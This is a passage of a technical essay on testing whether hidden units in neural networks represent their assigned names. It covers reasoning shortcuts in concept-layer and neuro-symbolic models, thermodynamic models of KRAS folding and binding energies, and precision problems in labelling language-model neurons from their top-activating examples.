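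Nelson and colleagues tested this recipe on four sets of pictures with known causes. One of their scores measures how far each hidden unit depends on a single cause, where 1 is best. An ordinary autoencoder scored 0.39 on average and 0.65 after ICA, while the best of three specialized methods reached 0.59. But on photographs of a real robot, one of the specialized methods scored 0.51 and the recipe 0.44. Nelson and colleagues used the known causes to choose the settings, so these are best-case results for the recipe, and a researcher without that knowledge shouldn't expect to match them.

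In their last experiment, Nelson and colleagues used microscope images of cells in which biologists had disabled a gene. They applied ICA to the activations of a published masked autoencoder and trained a classifier on some of the laboratory plates to recognize the altered cells on others. For all six genes they report, the classifier did better with the ICA components than with the rescaled activations alone or with a random rotation of them. For the gene MTOR, it ranked an altered cell above an unaltered one 70.5% of the time with ICA and 67.9% with the random rotation. The axes that ICA finds therefore separate biological differences from differences between plates better than arbitrary axes do. But the gain is small, and the experiment does not show which biological process any single component corresponds to.

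Labels chosen by people do not guarantee that hidden units represent the named concepts either. A network with a layer meant to represent human concepts can predict the right final label even when that layer represents the wrong ones, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. If the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended solution, the network may learn it in every run.

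## Checking a concept layer trained only on final labels

A concept layer is a hidden layer in which each unit is meant to represent a human concept. The rest of the network computes the final label from these units. In a self-driving car, the units might represent "red light", "green light" and "pedestrian", and the labels might be "stop" and "go". Engineers choose the concepts before training and often also supply the rule for computing the label from them, such as "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". Researchers call a system with such a rule neuro-symbolic, because a neural network recognizes the concepts and a logical formula computes the label.

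Labelling every concept in every picture is expensive, so engineers often train on the final labels alone and expect the rule connecting concepts to labels to give the concepts their meaning. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) describe a reasoning shortcut that can result. If the rule is to stop for red lights and pedestrians, a network may activate its "red light" unit for both and never activate its "pedestrian" unit. The car still stops whenever it should, so the final labels reveal no error. But if engineers then add a rule that lets the car proceed in an emergency when there is no pedestrian, the car will drive on even with a pedestrian in front of it, because the "pedestrian" unit stays inactive.

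Concepts like these have a limited number of values, unlike the continuous causes in ICA. So for a small task, one can list every possible interpretation of the concepts and count how many fit the labels.

### Counting the digit readers that fit

Suppose each input is two pictures of handwritten digits from 0 to 3. One small network, the digit reader, processes each picture separately and outputs 0, 1, 2 or 3. A fixed rule then computes the label from the two outputs. If the digit reader always gives the same output for the same digit, four numbers describe it, one for each digit, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible digit readers.

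Suppose the label is the parity of the sum (odd or even) and the training data contains all 16 pairs of digits. Here are the outputs of three readers that get every label right.

| Reader | Output for 0 | For 1 | For 2 | For 3 | Sum for a 1 and a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 + 2, odd |
| Parity only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 0, odd |
| Neighbours exchanged | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 + 3, odd |

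The full count takes four steps.

1. Two pictures of the same digit always have an even sum, and so do two equal outputs. These pairs therefore rule out no reader.
2. For two different digits, the outputs must differ in parity exactly when the digits do. So the reader either keeps the parity of every digit or reverses the parity of every digit.
3. If it keeps parity, each digit has two possible outputs, which gives 2⁴ = 16 readers.
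4. If it reverses parity, each digit again has two possible outputs, which gives another 16.

So 32 readers fit perfectly, and 31 of them are wrong.

When the label is the sum itself, two pictures of the digit a have the label 2a. If the reader outputs r for a, the rule computes 2r, so r must equal a. This holds for each of the four digits, so only the correct reader fits. The reader with exchanged neighbours gives the right sum for a 1 and a 2, but for two 1s it gives 0 instead of 2.

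This argument depends on the pairs of equal digits. If the data only contained 0 with 3 and 1 with 2, every sum would be 3. The outputs for 0 and 1 could then be anything, as long as the outputs for 3 and 2 brought each sum to 3, so 16 readers would fit the data.

Marconato and colleagues report a general condition that Wang and colleagues proved in 2023 for networks that use one reader for all k parts of the input. When all k parts have the same value, the rule must give a different label for each value. The sum of two digits meets this condition, but their parity doesn't. When the condition holds, a low rate of wrong labels guarantees a low rate of wrong concepts, but the guaranteed limit on wrong concepts shrinks only as the kth root of the label error rate. With two digits, reducing label errors by a factor of 100 reduces the limit on misread digits by a factor of 10.

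*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces reasoning shortcuts to symmetries in the rule. For example, exchanging 0 and 2 never changes the parity of a sum. The same symmetry explains why training can't correct the error. DeepProbLog, a widely used neurosymbolic system, computes the probability of a label by adding the probabilities of all concept values that imply it. For an odd sum, it adds the probabilities of (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and every other pair with an odd sum. Training raises this total, which doesn't depend on how the probability is divided among the pairs.

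### When the network also learns the rule

Many concept-based networks learn the rule together with the concepts. The digit reader's outputs are then unnamed symbols that someone has to match to digits after training. If the reader outputs 3 for every 0 and 0 for every 3, and the learned rule accounts for the swap, only the choice of symbols is wrong.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, make this tolerance precise. Let d be the true concepts, α(d) the concepts that the network outputs, β the learned rule and β₀ the true one. The network has the intended semantics if

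α(d) = ψ(P(d)) and β(c) = β₀(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))),

where P reorders the concepts and ψ renames the values of each concept one for one. The learned rule undoes both changes before it applies the true rule. A network that fits the data perfectly without having the intended semantics is a joint reasoning shortcut. Its concepts may be wrong, or its rule, or both.

Bortolotti and colleagues first count the shortcuts that are deterministic, meaning that every concept value leads to one definite output:

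number of joint shortcuts = number of pairs (α, β) with β(α(d)) = β₀(d) for every d in the training data − number of pairs with the intended semantics.

If the rule is given, only α varies, and the formula subtracts 1 for the correct reader. This is the count that gave 31.

When the label is whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 3 is odd or even, a learned rule is a table with 16 entries, one for each pair of reader outputs, and each entry is "odd" or "even". A reader can fit the labels with a suitable table as long as it never gives an even digit and an odd digit the same output. If it gave 0 and 1 the same output, for example, the pairs (0, 0) and (0, 1) would use the same entry, although their labels differ. If a reader uses only some of the four outputs, the table entries for the unused outputs have no effect.

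| Different outputs used | Readers | Unused table entries | Tables per reader | Fitting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 2¹² = 4,096 | 49,152 |
| 3 | 48 | 7 | 2⁷ = 128 | 6,144 |
| 4 | 24 | 0 | 1 | 24 |

Only the 24 pairs in the last row have the intended semantics, so there are 55,296 joint shortcuts. Most of them differ only in entries that the network never uses. If we ignore those entries, 60 shortcuts remain.

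Bortolotti and colleagues report 63 shortcuts for this task with the true rule and about 111,000 with a learned one. These figures match the counts above if we count each solution twice, once for each order of the two pictures, since 2 × 32 − 1 = 63 and 2 × 55,296 = 110,592. Their main text rounds the figures to 64 and 100,000 and gives the digits as 0 to 4, but the figures match a task with four digits, 0 to 3. With five digits and the true rule, 180 shared readers would fit.

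If the label is the sum, there are no joint shortcuts. Two different digits a and b can't have the same output, because then two pictures of a would get the same label as two pictures of b, even though their sums differ. So the reader uses four different outputs, the labels determine every table entry, and all 24 fitting pairs have the intended semantics.

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that when the count is zero, every network that fits the labels perfectly has the intended semantics, including networks that output probabilities instead of definite values. The theorem has three assumptions:

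- The input always shows its concepts clearly enough to determine them. An illegible digit would violate this.
- The true concepts determine the label, without noise or outside influences.
- Hedging doesn't pay. If two concept values lead to different labels, dividing the probability between them can't make the network more certain of a label than choosing one of them would.

An uncertain reader is a mixture of definite ones. If no wrong definite reader fits the labels, any mixture that includes one assigns some probability to a wrong label on some inputs. The third assumption is needed to ensure that uncertainty cannot compensate for this. DeepProbLog and several similar systems satisfy the assumption, but a network with an ordinary linear layer after the concepts may not.

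A count above zero means only that a perfect fit can be wrong. It doesn't give the probability that training will end in a shortcut, because training may favour some solutions over others. An engineer can compute the count before training. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues published a program that does this for a given rule and set of training examples in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024). For the parity of three bits, it counted 24 solutions when the data included all eight combinations and 192 when the data had a single example.

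### What trained networks learn

In their 2025 experiments, Bortolotti and colleagues trained several kinds of network on pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, with the sum or its parity as the only label. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a network's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect network scores 1.

| Network | Rule | Sum: labels | Sum: digits | Parity: labels | Parity: digits |
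|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | given | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| DPL*, a variant with a learned table | learned | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | learned | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Concept bottleneck network | learned | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Self-explaining network | learned | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Ensemble of DPL* readers | learned | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

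Most networks trained on sums recovered the digits, but none trained on parity did. Before scoring, a program matched each network's outputs to the true digits as well as possible, so the low scores aren't due to an unlucky choice of symbols.

Training seems to favor the simplest shortcut. Bortolotti and colleagues measured how many of the ten possible outputs each network used, and the result for DPL* and Deep Symbolic Learning corresponds to only two. A network that recognized only whether a digit is odd or even would also use two. The self-explaining network used nearly all the outputs but still misclassified about half the digits, so using many outputs doesn't show that they are correct.

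In practice, results on the sum task can also depart far from the theorem. The concept bottleneck network in the table was trained with a small extra term that encouraged it to use all outputs. Without this term, it still scored 0.98 on the sums, but only 0.74 on the digits and 0.37 on the learned rule. The task has no joint shortcuts, so either the fit was not close enough to perfect or the network violated the theorem's assumption about hedging.

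Shortcuts matter most when the inputs change. Bortolotti and colleagues trained the concept bottleneck network on parity without any pairs in which the first digit was even and the second odd, then tested it on exactly those pairs. One shortcut that fits the training data is to read even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, and subtract the second value from the first. This correctly gives 0 for two even or two odd digits and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one. But for an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1 instead of 1.

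| Extra supervision during training | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Examples of the rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Digit labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without digit labels, the network got almost every new pair wrong. Digit labels alone weren't enough, because a network that classifies the digits correctly can still learn a rule that works only for the pairs it was trained on.

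The 2024 benchmark repeats this test with simulated traffic scenes. Bortolotti and colleagues gave DeepProbLog the traffic rules, and it scored 0.80 on the permitted actions but only 0.49 on concepts such as lights and pedestrians. They then switched to rules for an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency, and the model's score for the actions fell to 0.62.

### What each remedy rules out

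The task with digits from 0 to 3, the parity rule and all 16 pairs shows what each remedy can achieve in the ideal case. Without a remedy, 32 readers fit the labels.

| Added to the parity labels | Readers that still fit |
|---|---|
| Different digits must have different outputs | 8 |
| Labels for the digit 0 | 8 |
| Labels for 0 and 1 | 4 |
| Labels for 0 and 1, and different outputs | 1 |
| A second task: is the first digit at least 2? | 2 |
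| Labels for all four digits | 1 |

These counts assume that the network processes the two pictures separately. If it receives both at once, it can output any pair of values for any pair of digits. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give a formula for counting the solutions. If n combinations of concepts lead to the same label, the network can map each of them to any of the n, which gives nⁿ possibilities for that label. Multiplying these numbers across all labels gives the total. When the label is whether the sum is even or odd, each label covers eight of the 16 pairs, so 8⁸ × 8⁸, or about 281 trillion, solutions fit. When the label is the sum itself, nearly 3 million do. Processing objects separately takes little effort and removes most of these solutions, but the engineer must be able to separate the objects, which is harder for a street scene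 than for two digits side by side.

Reconstruction is a way to force different outputs for different digits. The network has to rebuild the picture from its concept layer, which it can't do if a 0 and a 2 have the same output. Marconato and colleagues calculate that this reduces the number of solutions from 65,536 to 576 for the parity of three bits, when the network reads the bits together. In their experiment the network still learned a shortcut. But to rebuild handwritten digits, the network also needs units for style, such as slant and thickness. If these units also encode the digit, the network can rebuild the picture even when the concept layer gives a 0 and a 2 the same output.

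Contrastive training also discourages the reader from merging digits. It rewards the network for giving similar outputs to cropped, blurred or otherwise altered copies of the same picture, and different outputs to different pictures. In the 2025 experiments, contrastive training made the networks use more of the ten outputs, but neither it nor reconstruction improved the digit scores. Merging is only part of the problem, because seven wrong readers in the table give every digit its own output.

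A second task that shares the same concepts rules out readers that fit only the first. In the table, asking whether the first digit is at least 2 leaves only one wrong reader, which swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. An engineer who looks for shortcuts by swapping two values at a time would miss it, because every such swap here produces a wrong label. Marconato and colleagues point out that passing this kind of check is necessary but not sufficient. Finding enough different tasks that use the same concepts can also be hard.

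*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) describes labelling the concepts themselves as the most reliable remedy, though a costly one. The number of labels needed depends heavily on the architecture. If the network reads all concepts jointly, it grows in proportion to the number of concept combinations. If the network uses a shared digit reader, one labelled picture of each digit is enough in principle, provided the reader treats all pictures of the same digit alike.

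In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) tested this with one labelled picture for each digit from 0 to 9. Their network converts each labelled picture and some altered copies of it into lists of numbers, which are averaged into a prototype of the digit. If two training pictures have the sum 10, the program considers the nine digit pairs from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. It gives most weight to the digit pairs whose prototypes are closest to the two pictures, and trains the network towards them. The training pairs contained either two even or two odd digits, and the test used pairs with one of each.

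The network read 96% of the digits correctly. A method without labelled pictures reached 27%, so the labels could account for most of this gain. An earlier method with the same number of labels reached 85%, but its results had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points over ten runs. Galván-López and colleagues also tested their method on small Sudoku puzzles with parts of the method removed. They describe removing the prototypes as the most damaging change, but this lowered digit accuracy from 99% to 90%, while keeping only one candidate solution for each puzzle lowered it to 73%.

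Without concept labels, an engineer can at least find out which concepts are uncertain. A method called BEARS trains several readers that all fit the final labels but differ in their concepts. In the parity task, such readers could output any value from 0 to 3 for a picture of a 0, and the engineer would know from their disagreement not to rely on any of them.

### Extra information in a labelled concept layer

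Even a unit that detects its concept correctly may carry other information about the label, a problem called leakage. Leakage can arise because a concept unit usually outputs a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no.

Suppose a car should go at a green light unless road works block the lane, and the list of concepts doesn't include road works. The "green light" unit might output 0.98 when the lane is clear and 0.90 when it is blocked. Both values count as detecting a green light, so the lower one adds only slightly to the loss on the concept labels. The final layer can learn to stop the car whenever the value is below 0.94. The car behaves correctly, but anyone who reads the concept layer will see a green light and no reason to stop.

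An engineer can test for leakage by taking pictures with the same true concepts and checking whether the unit's value still predicts the label. For example, it shouldn't predict the label among pictures of green lights. The engineer can also round every concept to 0 or 1 before the final layer and see whether accuracy falls. This test is less conclusive, because rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty, such as whether a light half hidden behind a truck is green.

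Bortolotti and colleagues cite Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) and Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) among earlier studies of what concept layers represent, and note that this work examined individual failures without formally defining the intended semantics. The theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues includes such a definition, but it assumes that the concepts determine the label, which is false in the road works example. Galván-López and colleagues add that concept bottleneck networks remain prone to leakage when concept labels are scarce. The engineer can remove the incentive for leakage by adding "road works" to the concepts, and the green lights with unusually low values are a good place to look for missing concepts.

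## Adding a measurement that separates the hidden stages

In the parity task, a second question about the same digits left only 2 of the 32 digit readers. A second measurement can narrow the list in the same way. Biologists have done this with networks whose hidden units they call the "folding energy" and "binding energy" of a protein. The training data contain only the growth of yeast cells that carry mutated versions of the protein, not measurements of either energy.

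A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually has to fold into a particular shape before it can bind to other proteins. A mutation that replaces one amino acid can weaken binding by making the chain fold less often or by making the folded protein bind its partner less tightly. The difference matters for KRAS, a protein whose gene is mutated in about 10% of cancers, because chemists can use the mutations that weaken binding without unfolding the protein to find places where a drug might do the same.

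### From a mutation to a growth score

In *The energetic and allosteric landscape for KRAS inhibition*, Weng, Faure and colleagues (2023) attached one half of an enzyme to KRAS and the other half to a partner protein such as RAF1. When KRAS binds the partner, the halves meet and the enzyme works, so cells with more bound KRAS grow faster. Their network computes the growth score in three steps.

The first step computes the folding energy Gf by taking the value for unmutated KRAS and adding one number for each mutation present. It computes the binding energy Gb the same way, with a separate set of numbers. Training sets these numbers, which are the network's weights.

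The second step converts the energies into a proportion of molecules. At equilibrium, the number of molecules in a state of energy G is proportional to exp(−G/RT), where R is the gas constant and T the temperature. At 30 °C, RT is about 0.6 kcal/mol. Let the unfolded state have energy 0, the folded state Gf, and the folded and bound state Gf + Gb. With

a = exp(Gf/RT) and b = exp(Gb/RT),

the three states occur in the ratio 1 : 1/a : 1/(ab), so

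bound fraction = 1/(1 + b(1 + a)).

Without the partner there are only two states, and

folded fraction = 1/(1 + a).

A negative energy therefore favours folding or binding, and a mutation that raises the energy weakens that step. The *MoCHI* paper (Faure and Lehner, 2024) uses the same sign convention. b also includes the partner's concentration, and the formula assumes that unfolded KRAS never binds.

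The third step multiplies the fraction by a scale and adds an offset, because growth scores have arbitrary units. Unlike the wiring of the pathway-named networks, the formula also specifies how the rest of the network uses the hidden value.

### Two mutants with the same binding

The bound fraction depends on a and b only through b(1 + a), so many pairs of energies give the same growth score. Here are two of them.

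| | a | b | Gf (kcal/mol) | Gb (kcal/mol) | Bound fraction | Folded fraction without partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | −1.4 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Mutant 2 | 0.1 | 0.909 | −1.4 | −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

On its own, mutant 1 is mostly unfolded, but its few folded copies bind so tightly that half of all copies end up in the complex. Mutant 2 folds well but binds weakly.

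The last column suggests the second measurement. Weng and colleagues' abundance assay leaves out the partner and fills the cell with unattached copies of the other enzyme half. The halves then meet by chance, and growth rises with the amount of KRAS in the cell. If the cell keeps folded protein and removes unfolded protein, mutant 2 should score about nine times as high as mutant 1 once the offset is subtracted.

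Measuring binding to more partners would not replace the abundance assay, because each partner adds one score per mutant but also one unknown binding energy. Weng and colleagues tested six partners, so six binding scores have to determine seven energies, six for binding and one for folding. The abundance score supplies the seventh equation.

### Placing each mutation in several backgrounds

Weng and colleagues built more than 26,500 versions of KRAS, over 3,200 with one mutation and over 23,300 with two. A typical mutation appeared in ten backgrounds, meaning it was paired with ten different mutations.

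Testing mutations in different genetic backgrounds can separate folding from binding even without an abundance assay. Suppose unmutated KRAS has a = 0.1 and b = 0.1, so 90% of it is bound. Mutation F multiplies a by 100, and mutation B multiplies b by 10.

| Background | Bound fraction with F | Bound fraction with B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmutated | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Folding already weaker (a = 1) | 0.09 | 0.33 |
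| Binding already weaker (b = 1) | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Only the background with weaker folding distinguishes them. *Biophysical ambiguities prevent accurate genetic prediction* (Li and Lehner, 2020) describes the same pattern for a protein that binds DNA. If two mutations have the same effect alone, and each changes only folding or only binding, there are three possible combinations of causes but only two possible results for the double mutant.

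Backgrounds also make the abundance assay more sensitive. If one mutant has a = 0.01 and another a = 0.02, their folded fractions are 0.99 and 0.98, too close for most experiments to distinguish. A background mutation that multiplies both values by 100 changes the fractions to 0.50 and 0.33.

All of this depends on the fixed formula and on energies that add up. If the network could learn a separate folding energy for every double mutant, we could learn nothing about a mutation's effect in one background by measuring it in another. The formula also rules out the curved functions T that make units like m and eᵐ interchangeable, because the effects of two mutations would no longer add up in a unit that held a curved function of the folding energy.

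### Scale, offset and uncertainty

MoCHI, the program that fitted the KRAS network, learns a separate scale and offset for each set of scores. KRAS had 21 sets because each of the library's three blocks went through seven assays. The energies are in kcal/mol because the formula fixes how steeply the folded fraction falls as Gf rises. Doubling every energy would make the curve twice as steep, and changing the scale and offset of the growth score could not undo that.

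This works only if the mutants cover enough of the curve. When a is much larger than 1 for every mutant, the folded fraction is close to 1/a. Doubling every a then halves every fraction, and doubling the scale in the last step restores the original scores. The data would then determine the differences between mutants' folding energies but not their zero point.

Another program, MAVE-NN (Tareen, Kooshkbaghi and colleagues, 2022), can also learn the curve from the data when nobody knows the right formula. The hidden value then has no natural unit, because stretching it and compressing the curve leaves every prediction unchanged. MAVE-NN handles this by convention. It shifts and rescales the hidden value to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training data, then adjusts the curve to compensate. A further rule fixes the gauge freedoms. The program does neither step automatically for a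 physical formula that users write themselves, so they have to find and fix any remaining freedom before interpreting the numbers.

Learning the curve requires variants with more than one mutation. With single mutants alone, a mutation that halves the score might have a large effect where the curve is flat or a small effect where it is steep, and Tareen and colleagues call these possibilities "hopelessly confounded". But a small fraction of the possible double mutants may be enough. For GB1, a small piece of a bacterial protein that binds antibodies, about 500 double mutants, or 0.1%, were sufficient to recover the curve.

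The two programs estimate uncertainty differently. To get intervals for KRAS, Weng and colleagues ran MoCHI ten times, each time splitting the data differently into training and test sets and redrawing the growth scores at random within their measurement error. They counted an energy change as confidently estimated if its 95% interval was narrower than 1 kcal/mol, which still allows a or b to vary by a factor of about five across the interval. MAVE-NN uses its fitted model to simulate new measurements of the same sequences, refits the model to each simulated data set and reports how much the weights vary. Both methods show the effect of noise if the formula is right, but they can't reveal a wrong formula because every refit uses the same one.

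### Comparing the energies with laboratory measurements

A biochemist can purify a mutant protein and measure how tightly it binds or how easily it unfolds. The model was not trained on these measurements, so they directly test the names given to its hidden units. Faure and Lehner report correlations between such measurements and the energies that MoCHI inferred.

| Protein | Growth or binding scores used | Energies compared | Correlation |
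|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS | Abundance and six partners | Apparently binding only | 0.95 to 0.98 |
| PSD95-PDZ3 | Abundance and one partner | Folding and binding | 0.70 to 0.89 |
| GB1 | Binding only | Folding | 0.80 to 0.92 |

The KRAS figures are the highest, but they seem to support only one of the two names. Weng and colleagues took the reference values for their correlation of 0.95 from a 2004 study of how Ras proteins bind their partners, so the correlation is good evidence for "binding energy" but little evidence for "folding energy". Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so it would be just as high if every inferred energy were half the true one. Checking the scale requires seeing whether the points lie on the line where the inferred and measured values are equal.

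GB1 provides a stricter test of the folding energy because its data came from a test-tube binding experiment, without an abundance assay. The only evidence about folding came from the formula and the binding data for nearly all possible double mutants. Tareen and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula with MAVE-NN and compared the inferred folding energies with another group's measurements of heat stability for 812 single mutants. The energies explained 57% of the variation in heat stability. The unit therefore follows folding but leaves much of the variation unexplained, some of which may be error in either experiment.

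Weng and colleagues also compared the KRAS energies with the protein's known structure. Mutations that raised the folding energy were more common in the tightly packed core, and mutations that raised the binding energy were much more common where KRAS touches RAF1. When one position that touches RAF1 and one that doesn't are picked at random, the position that touches RAF1 has the larger average change in binding energy 80% of the time, compared with 65% for the raw binding scores. The network wasn't given the structure, so the improvement suggests that it removed some effects of folding from the binding scores.

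### What accurate predictions support

The fitted network explained 91% of the variation in binding and 74% of the variation in abundance among KRAS double mutants excluded from its training data. In *The genetic architecture of protein stability*, Faure, Martí-Aranda and colleagues (2024) tested whether such accuracy depends on the physical formula by comparing it with a simpler model for the SH3 domain of the protein GRB2. They made nearly all 32,768 combinations of 15 mutations and measured their abundance.

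In the linear model, each mutation changes abundance by a fixed amount. In the energy model, each mutation changes Gf by a fixed amount, from which the formula gives the folded fraction. On variants held out of training, the energy model had an R² of 0.93 and the linear model 0.87. The linear model did worse because a mutation lowers the folded fraction less when the protein is already mostly unfolded. A tenfold increase in a from 0.1 to 1 lowers the folded fraction from 0.91 to 0.50, but one from 10 to 100 lowers it only from 0.09 to 0.01. To do as well as the energy model, the linear model needed extra terms for pairs and triples of mutations, which by Faure and colleagues' count meant 715 parameters instead of 16.

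The energy model's advantage over the linear model depends on the test. In a larger set of combinations of 34 mutations, the two models scored almost the same (0.63 and 0.62) after training on part of that set. When Faure and colleagues trained them only on single and double mutants, the energy model reached 0.50 and the linear model 0.32, although 94% of the test variants had at least 13 mutations. That difference is harder to attribute to the energy model's flexibility, because the model had to predict variants far from anything in its training data.

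These results are evidence for a hidden quantity that adds up across mutations and affects abundance through an S-shaped curve. Folding energy has both properties, but other quantities can have them too.

Suppose that a protein is always folded. The cell makes it at a rate s, growth dilutes it at a rate k₀, and enzymes destroy it at a rate k₁. Its amount settles at

s/(k₀ + k₁) = (s/k₀) × 1/(1 + k₁/k₀).

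If each mutation multiplies k₁ by a fixed factor, the logarithm of k₁/k₀ is a sum over mutations, just like Gf/RT. The formula is the one for folding with a replaced by k₁/k₀, and the scale in the network's last step absorbs s/k₀. No abundance data could therefore show whether the unit should be called "folding energy" or "rate of destruction".

The binding assay may distinguish the two accounts, depending on what happens to bound protein. If enzymes destroy bound and free copies equally fast, the amount of complex is proportional to 1/((1 + a)(1 + b)), where a is now k₁/k₀. For a = 9 and b = 0.1, this gives 0.09, while the folding formula gives 0.50. But if binding fully protects the protein from the enzymes, the amount of complex is proportional to 1/(1 + b(1 + a)), and the two accounts agree on both assays in every background. Someone would then have to purify the protein and test its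 stability outside the cell to tell them apart.

### What the folding energy unit could absorb

Weng and colleagues state the assumption behind the name, that mutations change abundance mainly through folding. They add that degradation or other processes in the cell may skew the energies.

A mutation that halves the production of KRAS without affecting its folding or binding shows how large the error could be. The unmutated values are again a = 0.1 and b = 0.1, and the scale and offset are assumed to be already known.

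1. The abundance score falls from 0.91 to 0.45. To fit this, the network has to raise a to 1.2, which adds 1.5 kcal/mol to the folding energy.
2. The binding score also halves, from 0.90 to 0.45. With a = 1.2 and b = 0.1, the formula gives 0.82, so the network also has to raise b, to about 0.55. This adds 1.0 kcal/mol to the binding energy.

The network would assign two substantial effects to a mutation that has neither, but the double mutants could reveal the mistake. In a background where a = 1, halving production lowers abundance from 0.50 to 0.25, whereas multiplying a by 12 lowers it to 0.08. An analyst can look for mutations whose double mutants are consistently more or less abundant than the network predicts. A high overall R² doesn't rule out such mutations, because a few bad fits among thousands hardly lower it.

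Faure and colleagues also checked whether misfolded protein stays in the cell and counts as folded. GRB2's SH3 domain can bind its partner only when correctly folded, so they tested whether abundant mutants also bind. Among variants with nine mutations and normal abundance, 177 of 184 did. This is strong evidence that abundant protein is folded, but it doesn't show that scarce protein is unfolded, because the cell may have destroyed folded copies or made few copies to begin with.

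GB1 doesn't have this problem, because no cell produced or destroyed the protein. The most direct test of the name "folding energy" for KRAS would be a similar comparison between the inferred folding energies and the measured stability of purified mutants.

### Choosing the next measurement

The same procedure can be used for any network with a known route from the hidden stage to the output.

1. Write down how the hidden values determine the output.
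2. Find two different hidden values that give the same output.
3. Find something else to measure on which they differ by more than the measurement error.
4. Fit the network to both measurements, then look for two hidden values that still give the same results on both.

A single hidden quantity may also need a second measurement. *Changes in gene expression predictably shift and switch genetic interactions* considers genes for which cells grow best at an intermediate amount of protein. Slower growth can then mean too much protein or too little, so one growth score fits two folding energies. Combining two such mutations can have up to four possible outcomes. Measuring the amount of protein shows whether a mutant has too much or too little.

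The fourth step matters for KRAS because its folded form has stages of its own. KRAS switches between an active form, which carries the molecule GTP and binds RAF1, and an inactive form, which carries GDP. The three-state formula doesn't distinguish them. If only a share q of the folded, unbound copies is active, the bound fraction becomes

1/(1 + (b/q)(1 + a)).

Halving q therefore has the same effect on RAF1 binding as doubling b, and the network adds 0.4 kcal/mol to the binding energy in both cases. The abundance assay doesn't distinguish the two changes either, because both forms are folded.

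One of Weng and colleagues' six partners, K27, is an artificial protein selected to bind the inactive form. Many mutations at four positions, including two that touch the GTP molecule, weakened binding to most of the other partners but strengthened binding to K27. Weng and colleagues conclude that these mutations probably favour the inactive form. So for these mutations, "binding energy" is a misleading name if it means how tightly the active form holds RAF1.

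## Testing a name against the unit's activations

The formula for KRAS specified in advance which hidden unit should hold the folding energy. Trained language and image models have thousands of units and no such formula, so researchers usually name a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. If the ten pictures with the highest activations all contain a lamp, they call the unit "lamp".

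### From top examples to written descriptions

Bau and colleagues (2017) used this approach, in a method they called network dissection, to find units in image networks that respond to particular objects in natural scenes. Bills and colleagues (2023) automated it for text. They had the language model GPT-4 describe each of about 300,000 hidden units in an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each description to predict how strongly the unit would respond to the words of selected texts. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

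Predicting every activation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues (2024) proposed two tests that need less. In "detection", a language model reads the description and decides which texts contain words that activate the unit. In "fuzzing", it sees texts with some words marked and decides whether the marked words are the ones that activate the unit. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a similar score used in SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders. A language model writes a description from examples, then predicts which texts in a separate set activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions.

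For image networks, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) instead showed participants the nine pictures that activated a unit most and the nine that activated it least, then asked which of two new pictures also activated it strongly. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the participants with a measure of picture similarity, which agreed moderately well with people's choices in early layers. When they picked new pictures with less extreme activations, the choices became less accurate. An idea of a unit's meaning based on its top examples therefore predicts its milder responses less well.

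### What the top examples leave out

Suppose a concept occurs in 1% of inputs, and a unit is active on 2% of all inputs and on 80% of the inputs that contain the concept. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 contain the concept, and the unit is active on 80 of these and on 120 others.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Unit inactive | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
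| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The unit's recall, the share of inputs containing the concept that activate it, is 80%. Its precision, the share of inputs activating it that contain the concept, is only 80/200 = 40%, so most of the inputs that activate the unit don't contain the concept. Yet the top ten examples will all show the concept if the strongest activations are among the 80 correct ones. If a researcher instead drew ten inputs at random from the 200 that activate the unit, the chance that all ten showed the concept would be less than 1 in 10,000.

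Common scores can hide the same problem. The unit agrees with the concept on 98.6% of inputs, but a unit that was never active would agree on 99%. A test with equal numbers of inputs with and without the concept is also misleading. With 100 of each, the unit would be active on 80 with the concept and about one without it, so its precision would appear to be 99%. To find the real precision, the tester has to weight the results by how often the concept occurs in ordinary data.

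### One unit in four collections of text

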